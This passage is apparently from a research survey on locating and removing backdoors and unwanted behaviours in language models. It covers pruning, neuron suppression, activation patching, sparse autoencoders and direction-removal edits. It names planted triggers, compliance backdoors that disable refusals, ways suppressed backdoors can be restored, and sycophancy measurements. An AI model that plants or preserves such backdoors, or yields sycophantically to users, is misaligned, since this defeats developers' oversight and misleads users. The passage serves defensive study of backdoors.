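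The 96% is probably a mistake. The five success rates it is based on are identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for a different payload, misclassifying a text's sentiment. The same list gives an average of 84% for complying with harmful requests. If 84% is the correct starting point, pruning did not weaken the compliance backdoor at all.

The scoring method may explain part of the contrast with ToxScreen. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) follows the benchmark in using keywords to recognize refusals, and counts any other answer to a harmful request as a success. A model that writes only nonsense would score 100% on this test, but 0% on a test of a backdoor meant to cause refusals. Damage to a model therefore makes a backdoor that causes compliance look harder to remove than one that causes refusals.

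Iwahana and colleagues' own pruning test avoids this problem because they also report untriggered rates. They planted compliance backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Then they zeroed the half of these added weights that were closest to zero. The three backdoors still worked on 71–92% of triggered prompts, compared with 78–93% before. Without the trigger, the models complied with at most 2% of harmful requests, so they had not stopped refusing or started writing nonsense. The backdoors clearly survived, but weights close to zero are the least likely to matter, so the test does not rule out a small set of larger weights whose removal would end the backdoor.

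### Turning down a thousandth of the neurons

Li, Han and colleagues designed a method that looks for the neurons behind a backdoor instead of applying a general pruning rule:

1. Search for a string of three tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes the model respond to harmful requests much as it responds to harmless ones.
2. Keep the strings that often get the model to comply.
3. In each MLP layer, compare every neuron's average activation on harmful requests containing these strings with its average on ordinary harmful and harmless requests. Flag the neurons whose activation rises sharply or changes sign.
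4. Multiply the flagged neurons' weights by 0.1.

The method was tested on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each model received four backdoors, one at a time, all with compliance as the payload. Changing about 0.1% of the neurons reduced the average attack success rate from 65% to about 3%, whether the test used the strings from the search or the planted triggers. In the much larger Llama-2-70B-Chat, the rate fell from 57% to 7%. The models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks.

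This looks like strong support for cutting out a backdoor, but the method turns the neurons down without removing them. Li, Han and colleagues also varied the number in step 4. These are their results for one backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Flagged weights multiplied by | Attack success rate | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 86.5% | 48.9% |
| 0.5 | 15.3% | 48.8% |
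| 0.1 | 1.0% | 47.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| 0 (deletion) | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Deleting the neurons destroyed the model's ability to program. The same happened in Qwen3-8B, where the share of solved problems fell from 81% to 0.9%, and in Gemma-2-9B-it, where it fell from 60% to 1.6%. The flagged neurons are few, but the models need them to program, so the backdoor is entangled with that ability, at least for neurons selected this way. A more selective method might find a smaller set that can be deleted without this damage.

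At a tenth of their strength, the neurons still support normal tasks but no longer support the backdoor. The weights keep their relative sizes, so anyone who knew which neurons had changed could restore the backdoor by multiplying their weights by ten. In the terms used here, the method suppresses the backdoor without excising it. Li, Han and colleagues do not test whether further training would bring it back. They also report no control that turns down the same number of other highly active neurons, which would show how specific the flagged ones are.

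The defender needs the weights, some harmful and harmless requests, and the knowledge that the payload is compliance. The defender does not need the trigger in principle, but in the experiments a string had to reach 90% of the planted trigger's success rate to pass step 2, and only someone who knows the trigger can calculate that threshold. A real defender would have to choose a fixed cutoff.

The strings from the search are mostly gibberish and do not resemble the planted triggers, although they work about as often. They may be generic jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply whether or not it has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tried three gradient-based searches, including the one that Li, Han and colleagues adapted, and found only generic jailbreaks. Trying about 24,000 tokens one by one worked better. The planted trigger, which they had included among the candidates, ranked first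 in 14 of 28 cases. Finding a string that works is therefore weak evidence that a model has a backdoor, especially because Li, Han and colleagues do not report what their search finds in clean models.

Iwahana and colleagues' results may explain why turning down neurons found with the wrong string still stops the planted trigger. They measured how various triggers change a model's internal activations. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same kind changed them in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.8–1.0, where 1 means identical). Triggers of different kinds, such as a nonsense word and a Shakespearean style, still reached 0.6–0.8. Similar outputs may account for some of this similarity. But when the researchers planted a second compliance backdoor with a known trigger and then trained the model to refuse when that trigger appeared, the unknown backdoor's success rate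 fell from 78–93% to 1–7%. A second backdoor with a different payload did not reliably help. Compliance backdoors thus seem to share a mechanism for switching off refusals, which a defender can block without knowing the trigger, but only after guessing the payload.

### Attention heads that focus on the same words

A backdoor might also depend on particular attention heads. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that when a trigger is present, many heads in a backdoored Llama2-7B focus on almost exactly the same words. They suggest that the trigger is such a simple cue that the model barely needs the rest of the text.

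Their defense gives each head a safety score:

S = 1 − [0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × importance]

Similarity is how closely the head's attention pattern matches that of its nearest counterpart, and importance is how strongly the head affects the model's error, relative to the most important head. A head with a similarity of 0.99 and an importance of 0.5 scores 0.16. The defender treats heads scoring below 0.3 as suspicious and those scoring above 0.7 as safe. The defender then trains the suspicious heads to imitate the average attention pattern of the safe ones, and fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples, changing the suspicious heads least.

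Jin and colleagues tested this on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B with three attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 96% to 13% when the payload was a refusal, and from 91% to 21% when it was a change of sentiment. They think sentiment is harder to fix because it affects word choice throughout an answer and may not produce a concentrated anomaly in attention. This fits the ToxScreen finding that the negative tone is relatively spread out.

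The method does not remove any attention heads, but Jin and colleagues compared it with fine-pruning and PURE, two defenses that remove parts of the model. PURE removes suspicious attention heads. The table shows the average attack success rate over five attacks on each of two text-classification tasks. BERT is an older and much smaller language model.

| Model | No defense | Fine-pruning | PURE | Jin and colleagues |
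|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95% | 30% | 26% | 16% |
| Llama2-7B | 83% | 45% | 38% | 24% |

All three defenses worked less well on the larger model. Some of the attacks' remaining success may be ordinary error, since Llama2-7B still misclassified about 17% of clean texts in the two-class task after Jin and colleagues' defense.

Removing heads does much more damage when a model has to write text. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compared six ways of choosing which heads to remove without access to the trigger or a clean reference model, and the best one depended on the kind of trigger. Li, Han and colleagues adapted its gradient-based method and PURE to the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct models. The gradient-based method reduced the attack success rate from 81% to 50%, but it also reduced the share of programming problems the models solved from 49% to 12%. PURE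 reduced the attack success rate to 59% and the share of problems solved to 0.6%.

The heads that Jin and colleagues flag also contribute to normal function. In Llama2-7B with the refusal payload, changing their attention without fine-tuning the model afterwards reduced clean accuracy by 6 to 10 points. Fine-tuning recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Jin and colleagues' defender needs a triggered input but does not need to know the trigger or the payload. The method monitors a model in use and starts repairs when an input makes many heads suspiciously similar. An auditor examining a model before release has no triggered input unless a test prompt happens to contain the trigger.

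## Tracing backdoors through the components of language models

Pruning tests show what a model can still do without some of its components, but not what those components did. When Li, Han and colleagues deleted a thousandth of a model's neurons, they removed a compliance backdoor but also destroyed the model's ability to program. A backdoor may have a few components of its own and share the rest with the model's other abilities. Several groups have investigated this by tracing the signal from the trigger to the payload, one component at a time.

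### Patching, ablation and sparse autoencoders

For every position in the text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer's attention heads and MLP read from this list and add their results to it. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the list at the final position.

Activation patching compares two runs of the model. Researchers run it on a prompt with the trigger and store every component's output. Then they run it with the trigger disabled, but replace one component's output with the stored version. If D measures how strongly the model prefers French to English for the next token, the component's contribution is

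recovery = (D with the patch − D without the trigger) / (D with the trigger − D without the trigger)

For example, if D is 5.5 with the trigger, −0.9 without it and 3.1 with the patch, the recovery is 4.0/6.4, or about 63%. Patching in the other direction, from the run without the trigger into the run with it, tests whether the backdoor needs the component.

Ablation switches a component off, for example by replacing its output with zeros or an average. Researchers usually do this only while the model runs, so the weights don't change.

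A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations x as a sum of a few features:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ

Each feature has a fixed direction dⱼ and a strength hⱼ, which is zero for most tokens. Ablating a feature, by dropping it from the sum, tests whether the backdoor depends on it. Steering, which adds the feature's direction to the activations on ordinary prompts, tests whether the feature is enough to produce the payload.

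### How the Gaperon models recognize a trigger

Gaperon is a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. During pretraining, its developers planted two harmless backdoors for researchers to study. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make the models continue English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them continue it in German. In the 8-billion-weight model, the French trigger works 99% of the time. One group in Paris carried out all three studies described here and knew both triggers.

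*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the real triggers with made-up Latin phrases of the same length. Patching showed that the models form a representation of the trigger within the first 7.5–25% of their layers.

The researchers then listed the ten attention heads that contribute most to the trigger's effect. They also listed the ten that matter most for ordinary language choice, using French or German text without a trigger. Depending on the model and language, three to six heads were on both lists, whereas two random lists would usually share none. Many of the ordinary language heads also handle Italian and Spanish, for which there is no trigger.

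Ablating the shared German heads damaged both the backdoor and the models' normal ability in German, making them worse at predicting German text after the German trigger and after ordinary German. In the two larger models, ablating the shared French heads had almost no effect on either the backdoor or the normal ability in French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to produce it.

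### The path from the French trigger to French text

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-weight model, numbered 0 to 31. They found three stages:

1. **Recognition, in layers 3–7.** Attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the position of the last one. No single head has a recovery above about 3%, and the top ten together account for only 20–25%.
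2. **Transmission, in layers 8–30.** The signal stays in the residual stream at that position. For much of the way, classifiers trained to tell French from English label it as English.
3. **Output, in layer 31.** The last MLP turns the signal into a preference for French words, with a recovery of about 62%.

Recognition of the trigger depends more on its words than on their order. The trigger still worked at least 96% of the time when its three words were rearranged, except in fully reversed order, when it worked 70% of the time. Shuffling the tokens in a way that broke up the words removed most of the effect.

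The second stage matters to auditors because a search for unexpected French in the middle layers would miss this backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues also suggest that the signal is orthogonal to the model's normal direction for French, but the evidence for this is weaker because they could not find a stable French direction in layers 16–29.

At every layer, the backdoor's effect fell by about 95% or more when Kulumba and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last trigger position with its value from a run without the trigger. What they call a serial bottleneck is therefore a position in the text rather than a group of weights that could be excised. The residual stream there also carries information the model needs to continue the sentence, so corrupting it can produce nonsense. In a small check, they disabled the trigger with random noise, and 6 of 10 outputs were degenerate text, such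 as repeated characters or fragments of code. They did not systematically measure the harm to the model's normal French.

The two studies disagree about some components. Several of the shared French heads that Lasnier and colleagues identified are in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues found no component that clearly helped. The studies disabled the trigger in different ways and measured different outputs, which may explain the disagreement.

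### Features that detect the trigger and features that control the language

Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the 1- and 8-billion-weight models and found that many features that detect the trigger well have little influence on the payload. They looked for features that are active on the last token of a trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of triggers it catches with the share of its activations that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

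The table shows the best results from layer 15 of the larger model. Steering is the share of ordinary prompts on which the model switched to the target language, and the last column shows how much ablation reduced the switching rate on triggered prompts.

| Trigger | Source of the features | F1 | Steering | Drop after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
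| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

These are the best scores from several autoencoders, each tested on 100 prompts, so a typical autoencoder would do worse. But one autoencoder, trained on the residual stream, produced both large drops. Ablating its selected features reduced switching from 82% to 3% for French and from 92% to 0% for German. The text then continued in English at least 89% of the time, so the model had not simply broken down. The experiment does not show whether the model could still write French or German on request.

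The weak results for attention and MLP features fit the path that Kulumba and colleagues found. By layer 15, the signal is already in the residual stream. A component there can respond to it without passing anything on, like unit D in the made-up classifier. In the last layer, features that were active on triggered prompts mostly reflected the model's earlier selection of French, and ablating them did not reduce the rate of switching.

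For German, ablation worked but steering did not. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of German in the training data, less than 1%. That can't be the whole explanation, because when they trained autoencoders without any examples of the triggers, one of the resulting features switched 93% of ordinary prompts to German. A single direction can therefore be enough to produce German, but the features that detect the trigger do not provide that direction. The autoencoder that produced both of the large drops also had the same best detector for both triggers. This suggests that the model represents the presence of a trigger partly separately from the language that the trigger should produce.

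The experiment without trigger examples was meant to imitate an audit by someone who does not know the trigger. The autoencoders still contained fairly good detectors, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Ablating residual-stream features in layer 26 reduced switching from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German. However, the researchers used triggered prompts to choose which features to ablate, and a real auditor without such prompts would have had no way to pick out those features.

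### A detector, a route and a borrowed payload

Together, the Gaperon studies suggest that this kind of backdoor has three parts, each of which offers a different target for excision.

| Part | Where it is in Gaperon | What someone could remove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Attention heads in layers 3–7 | The weights that recognize the Latin words | Many heads share the work and may also process ordinary words |
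| Route | Directions in the residual stream | The ability of later weights to write along those directions | The directions may overlap with ones the model needs |
| Payload | The last MLP and some late attention heads | The machinery that produces French | The model needs it for ordinary French |

The detector is the most promising target for deletion, because recognizing a rare Latin phrase serves no other purpose in the model. It occupies few layers but involves more than one or two heads. The Gaperon studies did not permanently delete it and then measure the model's other abilities. Patching single heads can't predict the result of deletion, because it measures how much of the backdoor each head restores alone, not how much would survive if all of them were removed.

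This structure may explain why the trojan subnetworks in image classifiers are so small. The payload there is a single label, which takes almost no computation to produce, so the whole backdoor can fit into about 140 weights. Gaperon's payload is fluent French, so a subnetwork that produced it would have to include much of the model's language ability, even if the detector were tiny. It could then be impossible to isolate the backdoor in a very sparse subnetwork, but still possible to remove it from the model.

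Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way. Earlier, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) found that a different part of the model, the MLPs, mattered most to the backdoors it studied.

### Attention heads and circuits in other backdoors

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for backdoors planted through poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained a probe to recognize a backdoor's traces in the model's internal representations, then developed a method to attribute those traces to particular heads. Training the probe requires examples that contain the trigger, so the researchers had to know the trigger in advance.

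A forum post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reports reproducing the study's ablation and steering results in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, but disputes that the backdoor is gone. The usual test checks for one exact output, so if the payload is "I am sorry. I cannot help with that", a model that replies "We are sorry. We cannot help with that" is counted as free of the backdoor. The attack success rate can therefore fall to zero while the model still refuses harmless requests whenever the trigger is present.

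In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) ablated heads by making each one spread its attention evenly over the preceding text. They also knew the triggers in these tests. One Qwen2.5-7B model began its answers with "Aha" when the prompt contained "Current year 2024". Ablating a single head in the most important layer reduced the backdoor's success by 40% on average. The researchers then added two more backdoors, for which the reductions averaged 48% and 54% and ranged from 38% to 60% across individual heads.

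These effects are much larger than the 3% for Gaperon's early heads, but patching measures how much of the backdoor one head can restore, while ablation measures how much the model loses without it. If the backdoor needs several components at once, each can be necessary without restoring much by itself.

The reductions for the original backdoor were also suspiciously uniform, at 40–43% for every head. If one head carried the backdoor, ablating it should have had a much larger effect than ablating its neighbors. The result is better evidence for an important layer than for an important head. Even the evidence for a layer is uncertain, because Lin and colleagues do not report how the ablations affected normal answers, and general damage could also have stopped the model from writing "Aha".

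Damage is a less likely explanation in their second example, a model in which Rando and Tramèr planted a compliance backdoor. Ablating single heads in layer 5 or 11 reduced the backdoor's success by 97% on average. This test, like the one in *BackdoorLLM*, counts nonsense as a success for the backdoor, so the model must have started refusing again.

The important layers changed after Lin and colleagues planted more backdoors in this model. Ablating heads in layers 5 and 11 now reduced the original backdoor's success by only about 20%, while layers 4 and 7 had become critical. Further training may therefore make a map of a backdoor's location out of date. Lin and colleagues use the tendency of backdoors to merge as a defense. They add their own backdoors, then train the model to answer normally when the new triggers appear, which also weakens the original backdoor. This defense does not require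 the original trigger, but it retrains the model instead of removing any part of it.

The strongest evidence that a backdoor can be cut out of a model comes from *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026). They give each component a mask entry of 0 or 1 and train two masks together. One selects a small circuit that produces the payload on triggered prompts. The other selects the rest of the model, which has to answer normally with or without the trigger. Ablating a circuit that made up 0.42% of the model reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.4% and preserved more than 99% of the model's general ability.

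Li, Han and colleagues deleted even fewer neurons and did far more damage, perhaps because they chose neurons that reacted strongly to suspected triggers. The *SafeSeek* method searches directly for components the model can do without. A backdoor that seems entangled under one method may therefore be separable under another. But SafeSeek needs the trigger throughout its training, so it tests whether a backdoor can be removed, not whether an auditor could find it.

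### Removing a backdoor's direction

If a backdoor depends on a direction in the residual stream, a defender can edit the weights so that they no longer write anything along that direction. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) presents one such method, NEEDLE, for a defender who already knows the trigger. At each layer, NEEDLE averages the model's activations while it answers triggered prompts, subtracts the average for ordinary prompts, and adjusts the result to get a backdoor direction.

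This direction overlapped with the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. One version of Gemma-3-4B had a backdoor that made it insult the user, a payload unrelated to refusals. Removing b alone reduced the attack success rate to 5.5%, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered also rose by 14 percentage points.

To protect refusals, Kim and colleagues find four refusal directions and store them as the columns of a matrix R. They then edit each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

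u = b − RRᵀb

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

The vector u is the part of b that does not overlap with the refusal directions. After the edit, W′ writes nothing along b, but its output along the refusal directions is unchanged.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that b = (0.8, 0.6), refusal is the first coordinate, and a component writes (1, 1). Then u = (0, 0.6), and the edited component writes (1, −1.33). The refusal coordinate is still 1, and the part along b is 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 1.33 ≈ 0. This edit changes the output by 2.33, whereas removing b without protecting refusals would change it by only 1.4. The edit has to be larger when the backdoor overlaps more with refusal.

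This protection, combined with a correction for changes that build up across layers, reduced the increase in harmful answers in the insult example from 14 points to 6. Across six backdoors, the average attack success rate dropped from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen3-4B. Average performance on ordinary tasks fell by less than 1% in both models. The hardest payload to remove was refusing harmless requests, where up to 15.5% of attacks still succeeded. In that case, the method has to remove one kind of refusal while preserving another.

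### How quickly a removed backdoor comes back

If a repair has only suppressed a backdoor, the model should relearn it faster than a clean model learns it. Fu and Gao (2026) compared the two rates in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, mainly on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

They planted the backdoors with LoRA, which adds the product BA of two narrow matrices to each of the original weight matrices. For each of these additions, they found the output direction that changed most when the trigger appeared, then removed that direction from B. The attack success rate fell from 60.4% to 0%.

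Removing the direction also reduced the attack success rate to 0% when the researchers found it using polite endings such as "thank you" instead of the trigger. The added matrices are so narrow that they have few directions, and many changes to the prompt bring out the strongest one. But the defender has a large advantage, because the backdoor must be somewhere in the added weights. A defender who has the clean base model can also discard the added weights, along with anything useful they contain. In a different model, Spark-X2.6-4B, removing one direction hardly affected the backdoor.

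Fu and Gao then trained each repaired model on five poisoned examples. The first column of numbers is the average error on those examples during the first epoch, so a lower number means the model learned the backdoor more easily.

| Starting model | First-epoch loss | Attack success after one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, with one direction removed from B | 0.40 | 100% | 100% |
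| Backdoored, with six directions removed from both B and A | 1.98 | 0% | 100% |
| Clean base model | 2.27 | 0% | 100% |
| Trained on 1,000 harmless examples | 3.02 | 0% | 42% |

Removing one direction suppressed the backdoor but left the model much closer to relearning it than a clean model was to learning it. Removing six directions eliminated most of this advantage. The backdoor returned after two epochs, but the clean model learned it just as quickly, so its return is not evidence that part of it had remained.

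Fu and Gao also tested a version of NEEDLE, which left an attack success rate of 58% that rose to 100% after one epoch. But their version protects a direction that the added weights use on clean prompts, instead of the four refusal directions. It also leaves part of the backdoor direction in place, whereas Kim and colleagues' formula rescales the edit to remove that direction completely. The result is a reason for caution about protecting normal function within a small set of added weights, but it does not directly test NEEDLE as Kim and colleagues designed it.

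## Pruning behaviors that nobody planted

Researchers or model developers planted all the backdoors described so far. The behaviors that most worry alignment researchers may instead come from ordinary training. The fifth step of the inference is that those behaviors also depend on a small, removable part of the model. Researchers have tested this on two well-known faults of language models: answering harmful requests after a jailbreak, and abandoning a correct answer because the user disagrees. Nobody set out to teach models either fault, but neither is hidden, so examples are easy to collect.

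### Scoring every weight on two sets of examples

A model that refuses harmful requests can usually still answer them once a jailbreak gets past the refusal. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights behind this ability in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights. Their method has four steps:

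1. Jailbreak the model and collect its answers to 412 harmful requests.
2. For every weight, estimate how much less likely those answers would become if the weight were zero.
3. For every weight, estimate how much setting it to zero would change the model's error on 412 ordinary instructions, in either direction.
4. Set the weights that rank highest for harmful answers to zero, except those that also rank high for ordinary ones.

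The estimates adapt SNIP, one of the pruning rules that Chen and colleagues used on image classifiers. If L is the model's error on an answer, setting a weight w to zero changes L by about

ΔL ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w

For example, removing a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.02 would raise the error by about 0.01 and make the answer slightly less likely. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the researchers selected the top 0.001% of weights for harmful answers but spared any in the top 0.01% for ordinary answers. Across the three models, they removed about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or at most about 80,000 in the Llama model. They did not retrain the models afterwards.

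### How far harmful answers fell

A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1. An answer scored high only if it complied and gave specific, relevant information, so nonsense didn't count as a successful attack, unlike in some of the backdoor tests. In the hardest test, the researchers combined two jailbreaks by removing the weights behind refusals and supplying the first words of a compliant answer for the model to continue.

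| Model | Similar requests, before pruning | Similar requests, after | New requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

The "similar" requests come from the same collection as those used to score the weights. For these, the table shows the best result that lowered trivia accuracy by at most five points. The new requests come from another collection and use different opening words. The unpruned Llama model scored 0.67 on them, so pruning roughly halved its score. The unpruned Qwen models probably scored about 0.7, because they scored 0.70 and 0.73 when pruning was limited to the first half of their layers. If so, pruning reduced harmful answers by about 80% in the smaller Qwen model but only by about a third in the larger one.

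Pruning worked better against most weaker attacks. When the attack added an optimized string of characters to the request, pruning lowered the Llama model's score from 0.28 to 0.002. One exception was an attack that fills the prompt with invented dialogues in which the assistant complies. With 16 such dialogues, the pruned Llama model scored 0.25 and the unpruned one 0.22.

Pruned models also refuse more often, but this can't explain the results in the table, because the researchers had disabled refusals in the models tested there. Those models often wrote repetitive nonsense instead of a harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues measured ordinary abilities with refusals still working, so their tests may have missed wider damage from removing both sets of weights.

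### What else the models lost

Pruning lowered the Llama model's accuracy on trivia questions from 68% to 64% and its average on a set of reasoning and language tests from 63% to 58%. Half of those tests offer two answers and half offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5%. The model therefore kept about 80% of its above-chance score on those tests.

The largest losses were on harmless subjects close to harmful ones. When Orgad and colleagues asked for legitimate financial advice, the Llama model's refusals rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models usually still answered, but the smaller one now apologized first 73% of the time. The Llama and smaller Qwen models also nearly always refused to explain why a request was harmful. They could still explain it when the researchers supplied the first words, though the quality of the explanation fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 for Llama and from 5.0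 to 3.9 for the smaller Qwen.

### Random weights of the same size

Orgad and colleagues used a magnitude-matched random control to test whether removing any 80,000 weights of similar size would have the same effect. In each weight matrix, they sorted the selected weights into 20 groups by size and randomly drew the same number of other weights from each size range. Removing these weights had almost no effect on harmful answers or ordinary abilities in any of three draws.

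Removing random weights is an easy comparison, because most individual weights in a large model hardly matter. In a harder test, the researchers kept the selected weights and removed the ones ranked just below them. This also reduced harmful answers, but by less than removing the selected weights did, especially under the strongest attack. The behavior depends most on the top-ranked weights, but no sharp boundary separates them from the weights ranked below.

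The method does not separate every ability from the rest of the model. When the researchers used it to remove factual knowledge, the models' ability to give harmful answers also declined, roughly in proportion. Factual knowledge seems to be entangled with many other things a model does.

### Separation that comes from training against the behavior

Pruning removed harmful answers much more easily from models that had learned to refuse them. Orgad and colleagues compared successive training stages of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They disabled refusals and allowed pruning to lower trivia scores by up to ten points. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning reduced harmful answers by at most 39%. After the next stage, which trains the model to prefer acceptable answers to unacceptable ones, it reduced them by 94%. It reduced them by 40% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training.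 The comparison is not controlled, because later stages also involve more training in general. Model size also mattered. Harmful answers were inseparable from ordinary abilities in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and most separable in the two largest models.

This is discouraging for attempts to prune hidden behaviors. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests because they know about the problem. If that training is what makes the behavior separable, a hidden objective that nobody has noticed or trained against may still be entangled with normal function.

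The few selected weights are spread out. For refusals, Orgad and colleagues found that removing the relevant weights from five to seven consecutive layers worked as well as removing them throughout the model. For harmful answers, removing them from any consecutive quarter of a model's layers was not enough, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough.

Fine-tuning a pruned model on 30 harmful examples largely restored its harmful answers, although they were often less useful to an attacker than those of an unpruned model with the same fine-tuning. Much of the knowledge behind the answers must have remained, so pruning had at least partly suppressed the answers rather than removed that knowledge. Fu and Gao could compare their repaired models with one that had never had the backdoor. A similar comparison would be difficult here because it would need a model that had never learned about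 harmful subjects.

### Sycophancy and the ability to accept corrections

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, applied the same scoring to factual sycophancy, in which a model accepts a user's false belief. They collected 512 examples in which a model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly but gave in when the user suggested a wrong answer or expressed doubt. They then removed 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

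The pruned models gave in less often, even on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and their scores on general tests barely changed. But they also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and software tools, including when the correction was right. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of models following reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original set. Repeating the original selection with different sycophancy examples gave 70–85% overlap, so sycophancy and following reliable sources share only some of their weights.

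Larger, unpruned models showed a similar connection. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates rose to 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet.

The experiment does not prove that sycophancy and useful updating are inseparable. Shapira and colleagues left corrections from reliable sources out of the protected examples because they wanted to see whether pruning would affect them. Protecting these corrections might have changed which weights were pruned and reduced the damage. The method protects only the abilities that someone thought to include, and general tests can miss the loss of others.

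### Better evidence for excision, if examples exist

These experiments are better evidence for excision than the trojan subnetwork is. Chen and colleagues deleted all but a few weights, retraining after each round. Orgad and colleagues deleted a few weights from a finished model, left the others unchanged, and measured both the behavior and the model's other abilities, which is the test the second step of the inference requires. Their result does not show isolation, and they point out that a model with only the selected weights couldn't do anything.

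The method requires the investigator to already have examples of the behavior. Orgad and colleagues got theirs by jailbreaking the model, and Shapira and colleagues got theirs by disagreeing with it. An auditor looking for a hidden objective may not know what to ask for, and can't get examples from a sleeper agent without finding its trigger.

Examples of a related behavior may sometimes be enough to find the weights behind a hidden one. Weights that Orgad and colleagues found using only requests for malware also mattered for hate speech and for instructions to cause physical harm. But removing the weights behind factual sycophancy had no consistent effect on other kinds of sycophancy, such as excessive praise for a user's work.

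Orgad and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad advice misbehaves on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples of bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, collected its answers to 1,000 more prompts on the same subject, and used those answers to score the weights. They then removed the selected weights from the original model and fine-tuned the pruned model. It learned to give bad advice as well as the unpruned model did, but misbehaved less on other subjects. Removing matched random weights did not reduce this misbehavior.

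The researchers ranked the weights using only examples about the narrow subject. They still needed to recognize the wider misbehavior, because they chose how many weights to remove by measuring how often it occurred. They pruned the model before it had learned to misbehave, so the experiment shows prevention rather than removal.

### Training a model with most of its weights at zero

So far, researchers have looked for separable parts in models that nobody designed to have them. In these "dense" models, almost every weight is nonzero and a single neuron often takes part in many unrelated functions. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured how much mixing can occur. They trained a small model that could activate only eight neurons per layer at a time, then trained a dense replacement for those neurons. Each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 original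 neurons, so deleting one would disturb many functions.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues reduced this mixing by limiting the number of connections. They trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Unlike in ordinary pruning, the model has to learn its abilities under the limit.

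The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and another was to tell whether a variable held a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when they fixed every other component at its average activation. At the same accuracy, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predicted text equally well.

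The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head later uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Another circuit determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and it did, even in comparable dense models.

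Gao and colleagues tested each circuit in both directions. Keeping the circuit and disabling everything else preserved performance on the task, so the circuit was sufficient. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance, so it was also necessary. This is more than either the trojan subnetwork or the pruning of harmful answers established. But the second test measured only performance on the task, so it does not show that the circuit can be excised without harming the model's other abilities. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them, so deleting those components could affect other functions.

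### Circuits that the model may not use

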